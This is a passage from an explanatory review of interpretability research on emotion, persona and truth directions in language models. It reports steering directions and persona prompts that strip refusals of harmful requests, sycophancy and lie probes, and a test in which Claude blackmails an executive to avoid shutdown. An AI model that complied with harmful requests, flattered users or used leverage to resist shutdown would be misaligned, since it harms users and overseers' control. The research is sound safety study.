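The 27 emotions appear to form a ring when plotted along the two directions. Sun and colleagues measure how circular the arrangement is by dividing the points' mean distance from a fitted centre by the standard deviation of those distances. A perfect ring has an infinite score because all its points are the same distance from the centre. Llama scored 4.08, Qwen3-8B 3.13 and Qwen3-14B 2.76.

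The paper gives no score for shapes that aren't rings, but two are easy to calculate. In a round Gaussian cloud with spread σ in each direction, the mean distance from the centre is σ√(π/2) ≈ 1.25σ, and the standard deviation of the distance is σ√(2 − π/2) ≈ 0.66σ. The score is

1.25 / 0.66 ≈ 1.91.

In an evenly filled disc of radius R, the mean distance is 2R/3 and the standard deviation is R/√18, so the score is

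(2/3) × √18 ≈ 2.83.

Only Llama's score is good evidence of an empty middle. All three models score higher than the cloud, but Qwen3-14B scores slightly below a filled disc. Qwen3-8B scores slightly above the disc, but the difference is within chance variation, since the score for 27 random points from a disc typically varies by about 0.45 either way. Sun and colleagues also fitted the centre to the points, which tends to raise the score of any shape.

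An empty middle doesn't show that the points form a ring, because the score ignores where they lie around the centre. Two tight clusters on opposite sides would also score very high, and Llama's ratings look somewhat like this. Llama gave no emotion a valence between −0.30 and 0.50, and it gave only sadness and disappointment a negative arousal, so the pleasant and calm quarter of the plot is empty. Measured from their average, the 27 pairs of ratings alone, without any activations, score about 3.8. Because the regression is fitted to reproduce the ratings, a good fit should produce a similar score. Sun and colleagues point out that a good fit was not guaranteed, since the ratings concern single words while the vectors come from whole comments. That is a fair argument for the two scales, but it adds little support for a ring.

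Using the same collection of comments, Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found an arrangement resembling a V rather than a circle in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. They trained a classifier to separate each pair of emotions, treated its accuracy as the distance between the two, and drew a map that preserved these distances as well as possible. Neutral was at the point of the V, with pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant ones along the other. Llama-3-70B gave the same layout. Choi and Weber note that psychologists have also been moving from the circle towards a V, because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant states both tend to involve high arousal.

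A V is an open line with a bend in it. When Choi and Weber measured distance along the arms instead of straight across, they could flatten the map into a single sequence from unpleasant through neutral to pleasant. That makes valence a bent scalar, like the character count. Sun's steering results are consistent with this. Steering Llama towards pleasant text raised arousal by 0.49, almost as much as steering it along the arousal direction, and steering it towards unpleasant text raised arousal by 0.22. Sun's plot also leaves out neutral, the one category that Russell's model puts in the middle.

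Choi and Weber estimated that the distances between Gemma's 20 emotions have about 17 effective dimensions, so neither flat shape captures most of how a model distinguishes emotions.

### The same two scales in other models

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studied a much larger set of emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. The researchers averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. They found the main axes without using ratings, which avoids the circularity in Sun's method. Across the 45 emotions that had human ratings, the first principal component still correlated with valence at 0.81, and the second with arousal at 0.66.

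Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising and expect a simple model of word meanings to show something similar. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, largely confirmed this with Gemma 2 27B, which had no training as an assistant. The correlation with valence was already 0.48 in the fixed vectors that Gemma assigns to tokens before its first layer, and it rose to 0.72 two-thirds of the way through the model. As with the months of the year, much of the geometry may come from which words occur together.

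The evidence for arousal is weaker than for valence. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.67, but only in later layers and with all 171 emotions in the analysis, and did not count it as replicated. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) tested two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The correlations for valence were 0.76 and 0.83. Those for arousal were 0.45 and 0.41 with stories written by Gemma, but at most 0.21 with stories written by Apertus. Arousal is a weak second axis for a circle because its correlation depends so much on which model wrote the stories.

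In a true circle, opposite emotions should also point in opposite directions. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, found no such pair in any small model tested. The lowest cosine similarity was 0.32 between happy and sad, and 0.18 between loving and hostile. Claude's vectors for joy and sadness have a negative similarity. Part of the difference may come from what each study subtracted from its vectors. Jeong subtracted a neutral average, which leaves in each vector whatever all emotions have in common, while Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average emotion.

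### Steering refusal and sycophancy

Sun and colleagues then steered refusal and sycophancy with the same two directions, applying each one at every layer and token. The table shows the effect of the arousal direction on Llama's responses to HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The middle column gives the change in the log-odds that the reply starts with a word typical of refusal.

| Strength | Change in log-odds | Requests refused |
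|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | +5.20 | 93.5% |
| −0.10 | +1.89 | 90.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 86.5% |
| +0.10 | −2.18 | 82.5% |
| +0.30 | −5.63 | 59.5% |

Steering toward higher arousal reduced refusals. The log-odds of refusal fell almost linearly, by about two for each 0.1 increase in steering strength, as the simplified model of steering in the first section predicts. The refusal rate fell unevenly because most requests start with log-odds that strongly favor refusal. At a strength of +0.30, a refusal word was the most likely first token for 68% of requests, down from 91%.

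Steering at larger strengths changed refusal more, but it also made many outputs incoherent. At +0.45, refusal on HarmBench fell to 5%. At −0.45, Llama refused 86% of the prompts in XSTest, up from 8%. Between 29% and 71% of outputs under arousal steering at this strength were incoherent, and strong steering towards unpleasantness left up to 94% of outputs incoherent. At strengths up to 0.20, fewer than 2% were incoherent. The reliable effect on refusal of harmful requests is therefore several percentage points.

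The Qwen3 models needed strengths about seven times as large. In Qwen3-14B, refusal fell from 95.5% at −3.0 to 67.0% at +3.0, with almost no incoherent output. In Qwen3-8B, refusal hardly changed between −1 and +1, then fell to 67.0% at +3.0, where 17% of outputs were incoherent. Strengths aren't directly comparable between models, because adding the same vector changes large activations proportionally less than small ones.

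Arousal also shifted sycophancy, which Sun and colleagues measured as how often Llama chose the multiple-choice answer that matched the user's stated opinion. On politics questions, the rate rose from 78% to 84% at +0.30 and fell to 61% at −0.30. On philosophy questions, it stayed between 65% and 71%. Random directions had little effect on either refusal or sycophancy. More arousal thus made Llama more likely to answer harmful requests and to agree with the user.

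Valence had a less consistent effect. On questions about language research, making Llama more pleasant reduced agreement from 97% to 85%, and making it more unpleasant also reduced agreement, to 91%. The tests cover only agreement with opinions, so they don't show whether one influence can change both agreement and praise, the question that came up with the role vectors.

### An explanation based on first words

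Sun and colleagues explain these effects through vocabulary. Refusals and helpful answers tend to begin with different words. In Llama, 83.4% of refusals begin with "I", compared with 4.6% of other replies, while 19.1% of helpful answers begin with "Here". If the words typical of refusal have less pleasant and lower-arousal associations, then steering towards pleasantness or arousal will directly lower those words' scores. The model would then refuse less because the opening words of a refusal had become less likely, even if its judgement of the request had not changed.

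To test this, they picked 21 words typical of refusing or complying, recorded each word's score at the first position of the reply, and held it fixed at every later position. This cut refusals from 86.5% to 26.0% without steering, and from 90.0% to 44.0% with arousal steering at −0.10. Fixing the scores of 21 random words without steering changed nothing.

The experiment shows that refusing depends on being able to adjust these words' scores as the reply unfolds, but not that steering works through them. Steering added 3.5 points to the refusal rate when the scores were free to change and 18 points when they were fixed, so its effect grew, although Sun and colleagues say it collapsed. The recorded scores may already have included the effect of steering on the first word, so the test doesn't separate steering's effect through these words from its effect by other routes. Fixing the score of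 a word as common as "I" throughout a reply could also disrupt the text in ways that fixing random words would not.

More direct evidence is modest. Refusal words lie on the unpleasant side, at −0.011, and compliance words on the pleasant side, at +0.012. The gap is only a third as large along arousal, even though arousal gave the cleaner control. Switching off the 500 internal units most aligned with refusal words reduced refusals by about 5%, compared with 0.5% for random units. Vocabulary probably explains some of the effect, but Sun and colleagues don't claim it is the only mechanism.

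Arousal shifts refusal along a different direction from the one that Arditi and colleagues found. Their refusal direction lies 86.5° from the plane of valence and arousal, so only about 6% of its length falls within the plane. It also has a much stronger effect on refusal. Subtracting it at a strength of 0.30 reduced Llama's refusals on HarmBench to 2.0%.

### Whether the circle does any work

All of these effects come from pushing in a straight line along one axis. Sun and colleagues steered in 12 directions around the plane when they measured the emotional tone of text, but they tested refusal and sycophancy only along the two axes. Testing refusal around the full circle would not settle whether the emotions form a ring, because if refusal depends on a weighted sum of valence and arousal, it would rise, fall and return to its starting value either way. Moving further out in the same direction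 keeps changing the output for emotions, as it would with two scalars, whereas the answer for weekdays in Mistral depended mainly on the angle.

An emotion's position on the circle also poorly predicts its effect on refusal. Joy and sadness lie on opposite sides, yet at a strength of 0.30 both vectors raised Llama's refusals on HarmBench, from 86.5% to 95.5% for joy and 98.5% for sadness. Excitement, which Llama rated the most activated of the 27 emotions, raised them to 93.8%, although adding arousal on its own lowers them. These vectors all start from neutral comments, so they share whatever distinguishes emotional text from neutral text. This shared part may be what raises refusals, and the two axes largely leave it out.

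Sofroniew and colleagues found a similar pattern in Claude. Steering it towards happy, loving or calm made it more sycophantic towards users with implausible beliefs. Calm has low arousal, so Sun's result would predict that steering towards it reduces sycophancy. The two tests differ, and calm's pleasantness may matter more than its low arousal. But steering towards angry, afraid or desperate, all unpleasant and high in arousal, had mixed effects that depended on the steering strength.

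They also tested Claude in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. Steering towards happy and towards sad both reduced blackmail, so valence alone doesn't control it. Steering towards anger raised blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025 and then lowered it. The transcripts show that blackmail fell at high strength because Claude became so angry in tone that it exposed the executive's affair to the whole company, which left it nothing to threaten him with. The rise and fall is therefore not evidence of a cycle.

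Individual emotions seem to come in degrees. When Sofroniew and colleagues changed only the dose in a message about taking a painkiller, activation along Claude's "terrified" vector was higher for a dangerous dose than for a safe one, even though the user in the message felt fine. Graded tests like this are still largely missing for refusal. The vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, and the team found no sign of a lasting mood.

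Arranging emotions in a strict circle can also make them harder for a model to distinguish. Yamauchi and Aizawa (2026), in *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?*, trained models to place 12 emotions evenly around a ring and compared them with models trained only to keep the emotions apart. They scored how well the resulting clusters matched the emotion labels, with 1 as a perfect match. The ring lowered the score from 0.760 to 0.717 in mE5, a small text-embedding model, and from 0.725 to 0.579 in Llama-3.2-3B. Neighbouring emotions on a ring of 12 are only 30° apart, whereas a space with many dimensions can place every pair about 90° apart. The ring did better when there were only a few dimensions or a few emotions.

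Training mE5 only to tell emotions apart reduced the correlation between its emotion distances and distances around the psychological circle from 0.57 to 0.32. A model that has to distinguish fear from disgust, or pride from relief, may therefore keep much of the difference outside the plane of valence and arousal. Much of the difference between Claude's 171 emotion vectors does lie outside that plane, since their two main components account for only about 41% of the variation.

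## Persona as a space of roles and traits around the assistant character

A chat model normally speaks as a helpful assistant, but it can also play a pirate, a therapist or a demon. Researchers call the character it is playing the model's persona. Because a persona affects many behaviours at once, it could influence both refusal and sycophancy. A model might represent a persona as a position on a few graded scales, or as one of many separate characters.

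### From a description of a trait to a vector

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced a way to turn a short written description of a trait into a direction, called a persona vector. Lambert (2026) explains the steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given a description of sycophancy, for example, a language model writes pairs of system prompts (the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts), with one prompt to bring out the trait and one to suppress it. The model under study then replies under both prompts. Researchers average its activations over the tokens of each reply, take the difference in means between the two sets of replies at each layer, and keep the vector that steers the model best.

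Persona vectors can predict a trait before it appears. The further the activation at the last token of a prompt lies along the vector, the more strongly the reply will show the trait. Developers can also screen training data by measuring how far each example's activations shift along the vector from the model's usual ones, which can catch harmful examples that text filters miss. They can also add the vector for an unwanted trait during training, which makes the model less likely to acquire the trait because it no longer has to move in that direction to fit the data.

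Steering with these vectors appears to change a trait gradually. In Lambert's account, a model steered towards "evil" gives slightly less ethical advice at strength 0.5, suggests manipulation at 1.5, and produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm at 2.5. But the vector comes only from prompts that demand or forbid the trait, so the range in between remains untested.

Vectors for different traits can also overlap. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) found that eight persona vectors effectively spanned only 1.85 to 3.74 dimensions, depending on the model. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites similar dependence among vectors for the Big Five personality traits.

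### A map of 275 roles

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) maps whole characters instead of single traits in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. It uses 275 roles, ranging from editor and gamer to ghost and hive. For each role, each model answered the same 240 questions under five system prompts, giving 1,200 replies. Another language model judged whether each reply fully played the role, partly played it while still identifying as an AI, or did not play it. Lu and colleagues averaged the full and partial performances separately, so one role could produce two vectors.

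The vectors varied in fairly few dimensions. Four principal components captured 70% of the variation in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. In all three models, the first component ran from theatrical or fantastical characters, such as bard and ghost, to roles close to the assistant's own job, such as reviewer and consultant. The default assistant lay 3% of the full range from the end of this component, but at least 27% from either end of each of the next nine.

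Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits, such as calm, flippant and bitter. Explaining 70% of the variance in the trait vectors took four components in Gemma and Qwen and seven in Llama. The first component again had traits expected of an assistant, such as conscientious and methodical, at one end and discouraged traits at the other. The table shows the correlations between models in where the roles and traits lie along each component.

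| Component | Roles: Qwen and Llama | Roles: Gemma and either | Traits: Qwen and Llama | Traits: Gemma and either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | above 0.92 | above 0.92 | above 0.81 | above 0.81 |
| Second | 0.89 | below 0.61 | 0.86 | above 0.70 |
| Third | 0.56 | near 0 | 0.91 | above 0.72 |

For roles, only the first component is clearly common to all three models. In Qwen and Llama, the second component separates collective beings, such as a swarm, from individuals, while in Gemma it separates informal roles from systematic ones. The trait components are more consistent across the models.

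The first component is prominent partly because of how the team built the data. Llama produced 377 vectors and Qwen 463 from 275 roles, so at least 102 roles in Llama and 188 in Qwen had both a full and a partial version. Those two versions differ in whether the model still calls itself an AI, which adds variation along the direction that the first component seems to measure. A different set of personas also gives different components. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) included refusing and frustrated personas, cultural identities, and writing styles such as heavy use of emoji. Its first component ran from refusal to frustration.

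For their interventions, Lu and colleagues used the Assistant Axis, which is the average activation of the default assistant minus the average of all fully played roles. This direction doesn't depend on the order of the components. Subtracting any two different averages gives a direction, so the better evidence for the axis is that its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model, and that moving along it changed behaviour.

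The axis seems to draw on characters that models learn before post-training. When Lu and colleagues added the chat models' axis to the base versions of Gemma and Llama, the base models more often described their purpose as that of a therapist or consultant, and less often as a religious one. The first three components were also similar in Gemma's base and chat models, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. This is weaker evidence, because the base model processed replies that the chat model had written, so the similarity may come from the shared text.

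### Traits and human impressions

The leading trait directions resemble the way people judge one another. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) estimated directions in Qwen2.5-7B for 385 scales with opposite ends, such as joyful and miserable, and compared them with millions of volunteers' ratings of fictional characters. They treated two traits as related in the ratings if characters who scored high on one tended to score high on the other, and as related in the model if their directions were similar. The two sets of relations correlated at 0.77, or 0.71 after the team removed comparisons between near-synonyms.

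Two components accounted for 59% of the variation in the model's trait directions. One separated the traits knowledgeable and diligent from ignorant and lazy, and the other separated warm and kind from cold and cruel. In 1968, psychologists found much the same two dimensions, intellectual and social, in human judgements.

These results support a shared set of scales, but they don't test the middle of any scale. Geng and colleagues kept only replies that a language model scored above 70 or below 30 out of 100 for the trait. They also projected lines spoken by 256 other characters onto the directions and compared the profiles with the volunteers' ratings. The median correlation was 0.33, but each correlation compares different traits within one character, so it doesn't show whether a moderately brave character falls between a coward and a hero. The same data could test this, because the volunteers'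 ratings run from 1 to 100.

### Steering and capping the assistant

Lu and colleagues steered the models away from the assistant while asking them questions such as "Where did you come from?" They assigned the models 50 roles that models usually adopt while still calling themselves an AI. Told to be an economist, Qwen normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. With some steering, it answered that it was born in São Paulo, and with more, it gave mystical advice about finding freedom. Qwen took on human identities more often, Gemma took on nonhuman ones more often, and Llama took on both about equally.

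This looks more like passing through several characters than becoming gradually less of an assistant. But the judging model had to place each reply in a category, such as assistant, human or nonhuman, so the results would have looked categorical either way. Some replies fall between these categories. In one test without steering, Gemma introduced itself as a judge called LawBot and explained in the same sentence that it was an AI.

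Models also move along the axis without steering. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed near the assistant during coding and writing tasks but drifted away when users described emotional problems or pressed them about their own awareness. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. So the drift is mostly a response to the latest message rather than a gradual buildup over the conversation.

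The further a reply was from the assistant along the axis, the more likely the next reply was to be harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But position on the axis doesn't identify which character has replaced the assistant. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, though the demon gives more harmful answers.

To keep a model near its default character, Lu and colleagues developed activation capping. For an axis v of length 1 and a threshold τ, the new activation is

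h' = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0).

With τ = 5, an activation that measures 3 along the axis moves up to 5, while one that measures 7 stays at 7. Unlike steering, capping doesn't change activations that are already assistant-like enough. The researchers set τ near the assistant's typical position and capped 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama.

Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 prompts that tell the model to play a character willing to give harmful help. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. They chose the layers and threshold by their results on these same tests, so the measured reduction may be somewhat too high. A reduction of that size would still leave roughly a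 quarter to a third of attempts successful.

### Do roles form clusters?

Lu's map can't show whether roles are separate clusters or parts of a continuum, because each point is an average of up to 1,200 replies. The map would show two points for teacher and tutor if the teacher replies formed a tight group with empty space between them and the tutor replies. It would also show two points if both sets of replies spread out and overlapped almost completely, with slightly different averages. Separating full from partial performances before averaging makes this even harder to judge, since it divides replies that might have formed a continuous range.

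Other maps have the same limitation. *PersonaManifold* (2026) treats about 2,000 personas as points on a curved surface but averages each persona over 40 questions. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), which examines what in a model could count as an individual mind, notes that a low-dimensional persona space does not provide discrete targets.

Single conversations give some evidence of intermediate positions. In one, Llama moved slowly away from the assistant over many turns as a distressed user grew attached to it. In another, Qwen began as a seller of inside information, then returned to the assistant's range after the user asked for ordinary explanations. When the user next asked for help with a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, though it had consistently helped with earlier unethical requests. But each position is an average over a reply's tokens, so a reply that alternated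 between two characters would also land between them. A better test would plot individual tokens, and replies from roles that differ by small steps, such as increasingly informal teachers.

### One assistant in 31 languages

If every model has a scale for how assistant-like it is, that scale should work in any language. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) tested this in Qwen3-32B by rebuilding the Assistant Axis separately in English and 30 other languages, using 30 of Lu's roles and 50 of the questions. Cosine similarity with the English axis averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish.

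Sampling noise can't explain most of the gap. Two separate English runs had a similarity of 0.969, and two Swahili runs had 0.886. If the true axes were identical, noise of this size would reduce the similarity between English and Swahili only to about

√(0.969 × 0.886) ≈ 0.93,

far above 0.378. Repeating a run would not reveal errors in the translated prompts, though. A language model translated them, and no native speakers checked the results.

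The axis was closer to the English one in languages that are more common on the web. The average similarity was 0.846 for the most common languages, 0.777 for the middle group and 0.577 for the rarest. The trend was the same in Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Chinese was the exception in Qwen, where its similarity was 0.621 even though it is common on the web. Its axis was also the longest, so the assistant and the other characters were further apart in Chinese than in any other language. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's Chinese assistant may include a rule-following component that the English one lacks.

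The axes are still similar across most languages, with an average similarity of 0.785 among the 29 languages other than Chinese. To see how much the differences matter, Yoo and colleagues steered Qwen in nine languages while prompting it to play an amoral character. Steering towards the assistant reduced harmful help from 51.1% to 22.9%, and at the highest strengths the English axis worked about as well as the language's own. Steering away from the assistant raised harmful help to 57.7% at one strength. In that direction, a language's own axis produced 2.1 points more harmful help on average than the English axis. That difference is small next to the 28-point fall from steering towards the assistant, but it is a sizeable part of the 6.6-point increase from steering away.

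A threshold set in English transfers to other languages much less well than the direction itself. The default assistant lay below the English threshold in all 30 other languages, and furthest below it in the rarest ones. Capping at that threshold would therefore alter the model's ordinary state in all of them.

### Whether persona controls refusal

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) argues that a model's persona determines whether it expresses a refusal that it has already computed. Zhong and Li first checked that persona vectors have the expected effects in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For four pairs of opposed traits, such as hostile and patient, they estimated a separate vector for each trait by contrasting it with its absence. They then scored the steered replies for hostility and emotional attunement. The two vectors in each pair had roughly mirror-image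 effects on these scores, as expected if they were opposite ends of one scale. However, if the absence of hostility looks much like patience, some of this symmetry comes from the method.

To test refusal, they used a vector for a "compliant" persona. They added it at layer 20, where its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Its similarity with the Assistant Axis was also low, at 0.10 and 0.13. Even so, adding it nearly eliminated refusals in Llama. The table shows the share of 313 harmful requests that each model refused.

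| Intervention | Llama refused | Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Compliant vector added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| The same, with the refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| The same, with the refusal direction added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 70.0% |
| The same, with the compliant direction ablated at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| The same, with a random direction ablated at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

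With the compliant vector, 42% of Llama's replies were harmful and 56% were neither refusals nor harmful. The latter were typically incoherent or off-topic, so fewer refusals did not always mean more harmful help.

Zhong and Li reason that if persona blocked the computation of refusal, adding the refusal direction in early layers should restore refusal. Adding it worked only after layer 20, so they conclude that persona acts in the late layers. But the early addition may have failed because it disrupted the text. In Llama, one safety classifier flagged 98% of the resulting replies as unsafe, while another judge found almost no harmful information in them.

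Ablation at layer 22 is the strongest result, because removing the compliant direction restored most refusals and removing a random one did not. Zhong and Li emphasise a higher figure, 96.8% for ablation at layer 20 in Llama, but they also add the vector at that layer, so removing it there mostly undoes the steering. Ablation at layer 18 had no effect, as expected, because the vector is added two layers later. The pattern across layers therefore largely reflects where the researchers intervened and can't show where persona normally acts.

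The "compliant" vector may also not represent a persona in the usual sense. Half of the prompts used to compute it told the model to answer fully and directly, while the other half told it to refuse, evade and lecture. It therefore contrasts answering with refusing, much like the standard refusal direction, though it was estimated from different prompts. Wollschläger and colleagues had already found that many nearly perpendicular directions control refusal, and the compliant vector could be another. The case for persona as a separate control would be stronger with a character whose description doesn't mention refusing, and with an ablation in an unsteered model.

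Lu's results suggest that a persona can influence harmful behaviour without acting mainly through refusal. When the team steered models towards the assistant persona, refusals rose only slightly in some models. More often, the models addressed the topic harmlessly, such as by suggesting a boycott instead of sabotage.

### The same trait in different settings

A person who takes risks may still give cautious advice. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, looked for similar differences between language models' own choices and the advice they give. They wrote 3,200 scenarios covering 20 patterns of behaviour, including organisation, financial risk, obedience and sincerity. Each scenario offers two sensible options, such as sorting the groceries or leaving them in their bags. The model chooses for itself, advises someone on everyday life, recommends a strategy for a task,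 or carries out the task.

Models were consistent within one setting but less so across settings. When Liu and colleagues split the scenarios within a setting in half, the profiles of the 20 patterns from the two halves had an average correlation of 0.93. Between settings, the average fell to 0.76, and it was only 0.63 between a model's decisions and its execution of tasks. For a typical pattern, the share of choices in one direction varied by 23 percentage points across the four settings. Questionnaires were also a poor guide to behaviour, since models' self-descriptions differed from their choices by an average of 23 points.

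The model's starting point varied between settings, but one direction could move it in all of them, so the settings seem to share a direction, as languages seem to. Liu and colleagues call such a direction a behavioural mode axis. They estimated each axis from first-person reasons for choosing one option or the other, then steered seven models. Across all settings, the models chose the target option an average of 21% of the time without steering, 83% with steering towards it and 10% with steering away. The difference between steering towards and steering away was 80 points for the model's own decisions and 67 points for carrying out tasks. These rates, like the averaged refusal rates, can't show whether a trait has intermediate levels.

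A persona can also change how other traits relate. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) compared 528 pairs of directions in Llama 3.1 8B while the model played a liberal and then a conservative. A pair's cosine similarity differed between the two personas by an average of 0.099 at the last token, and by about half as much when averaged over the text. Steering one trait could therefore affect other traits differently depending on the persona.

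The text used to estimate an axis also mattered. Liu and colleagues built a second set of axes from the models' final answers instead of their reasons, and the two kinds had an average cosine similarity of only 0.37. Both could make Llama-3.1-8B choose to leave groceries in their bags. The axis from reasons produced a reply about liking to be spontaneous and flexible, while the axis from answers produced an apathetic reply about not being in the mood to unpack. Persona vectors also come from replies, so they too may mix a trait with the tone of those replies.

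## Honesty as a mix of general and topic-specific directions

A model playing a flat-earther will say the Earth is flat, although the same model denies this when it speaks as an assistant. To call this a lie, we need a view on what the model believes. Researchers studying honesty therefore have to ask separately whether a statement is true, whether the model represents it as true, and whether the model is being honest when it makes the statement.

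A statement's truth, the model's belief in it and the model's honesty in saying it can differ. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It would be honest but wrong if it answered "Sydney", and dishonest but correct if it answered "Canberra" because the user seemed to want that answer. Most experiments use easy facts, such as which country a city is in, and the model's beliefs about these are nearly always correct. A probe that separates true from false statements in such data could therefore be detecting truth, belief or honesty.

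In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) define a model's belief as whatever it consistently says as the default assistant when it has no reason to lie. They check for consistency by sampling five answers to each question. They count any statement that contradicts this belief as a lie, so a model playing a flat-earther is lying even though its statement fits the role. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because a false statement can mislead a user regardless of what produced it.

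### The search for one truth direction

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported that a single direction separated the activations of true statements from those of false ones, and that it carried over across topics. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared their probes with a classifier that used only the wording. Both were trained on statements comparing two numbers and tested on statements about Spanish translations. The wording classifier scored 0.49, about the same as guessing, while the probes for a 13-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model both scored 0.97, so the direction captured much more than surface wording. But when the probes were trained only on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, the larger model's probe scored 0.55 and the smaller model's scored 0.07, getting nearly all of them backwards.

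Statements containing "not" caused similar failures. In 2024, Bürger and colleagues explained them with two directions instead of one. In the notation of Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, the activation for a statement is approximately

h = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P,

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The vector t_P depends on polarity, meaning whether the statement contains "not". The product τp equals 1 whenever the statement would be true without its "not", so "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" have the same value.

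Moving from false to true shifts the activation by 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and by 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. If the two vectors are perpendicular and have lengths g and q, the cosine similarity between these shifts is

(g² − q²) / (g² + q²).

A probe trained on affirmative statements should therefore work on negated ones when g is larger, do no better than chance when the lengths are equal, and give reversed answers when q is larger.

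All three cases appear in one model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) measured both directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and t_G about 10%, which corresponds to a cosine of roughly −0.58. From layer 4 to layer 10, probes trained on affirmative statements ranked negated ones almost perfectly backwards. At layer 12, which Bürger's team had analysed, each direction explained about 33%. In the middle layers, t_G then explained more than t_P, and probes trained on affirmative statements also worked on negated ones. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed feature of how it represents truth.

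Whether truth probes trained on affirmative statements work on negated ones also depends on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and counted any AUROC above 0.5 on the negated versions as a success. The probes succeeded on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They attribute the trend to more capable models representing truth more consistently. However, they probed the 8B model at layer 12, where Poulis's team found the two directions evenly matched, so a deeper layer might have done better. The signal clearly comes from training, because the same probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on a copy of the model with random weights and 1.0 on the trained one.

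Other changes to the statements also shift the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the new direction was nearly perpendicular to the old one. Difficulty also affects the direction. A probe trained on statements counting how many of two cities are in a given country scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82.

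Some researchers concluded that there is no general truth direction. Azizian and colleagues argued in 2025 that truth directions for different tasks are nearly perpendicular, and *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) found the same for directions that predict whether a model's own answer is correct.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both sides are partly right, because a model can contain general and topic-specific truth directions at once. They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five kinds of truth:

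- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C)
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical, where the model judges whether an action is wrong

In every set except the ethical one, a user asks for a fact and the researchers supply a true or false statement as the assistant's reply. There are about 1,200 statements of each kind.

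They added two kinds of lie. For sycophantic lies, they asked the model a science or mathematics question, recorded its answer, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. A reply counted as a lie if the model dropped its original answer to agree with the expert. The honest replies came from matching prompts in which the expert preferred the model's original answer, so the model agreed with the expert in both cases.

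For expectation-inverted lies, the prompt is "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." The user expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues count the true ones as lies.

Every probe did almost perfectly on held-out examples of the kind it was trained on. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, and on several existing tests in which a model lies to reach a goal, such as concealing insider trading. They scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. Transfer in the other direction was also poor, and a probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth, which means it tended to rank statements backwards.

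The score of 0.55 on expectation-inverted lies suggests that the probes respond both to factual truth and to whether the reply fits the request. A probe that responded only to factual truth would score near 0, because every true statement in this set counts as a lie, while one that responded only to whether the reply fits the request would score near 1.

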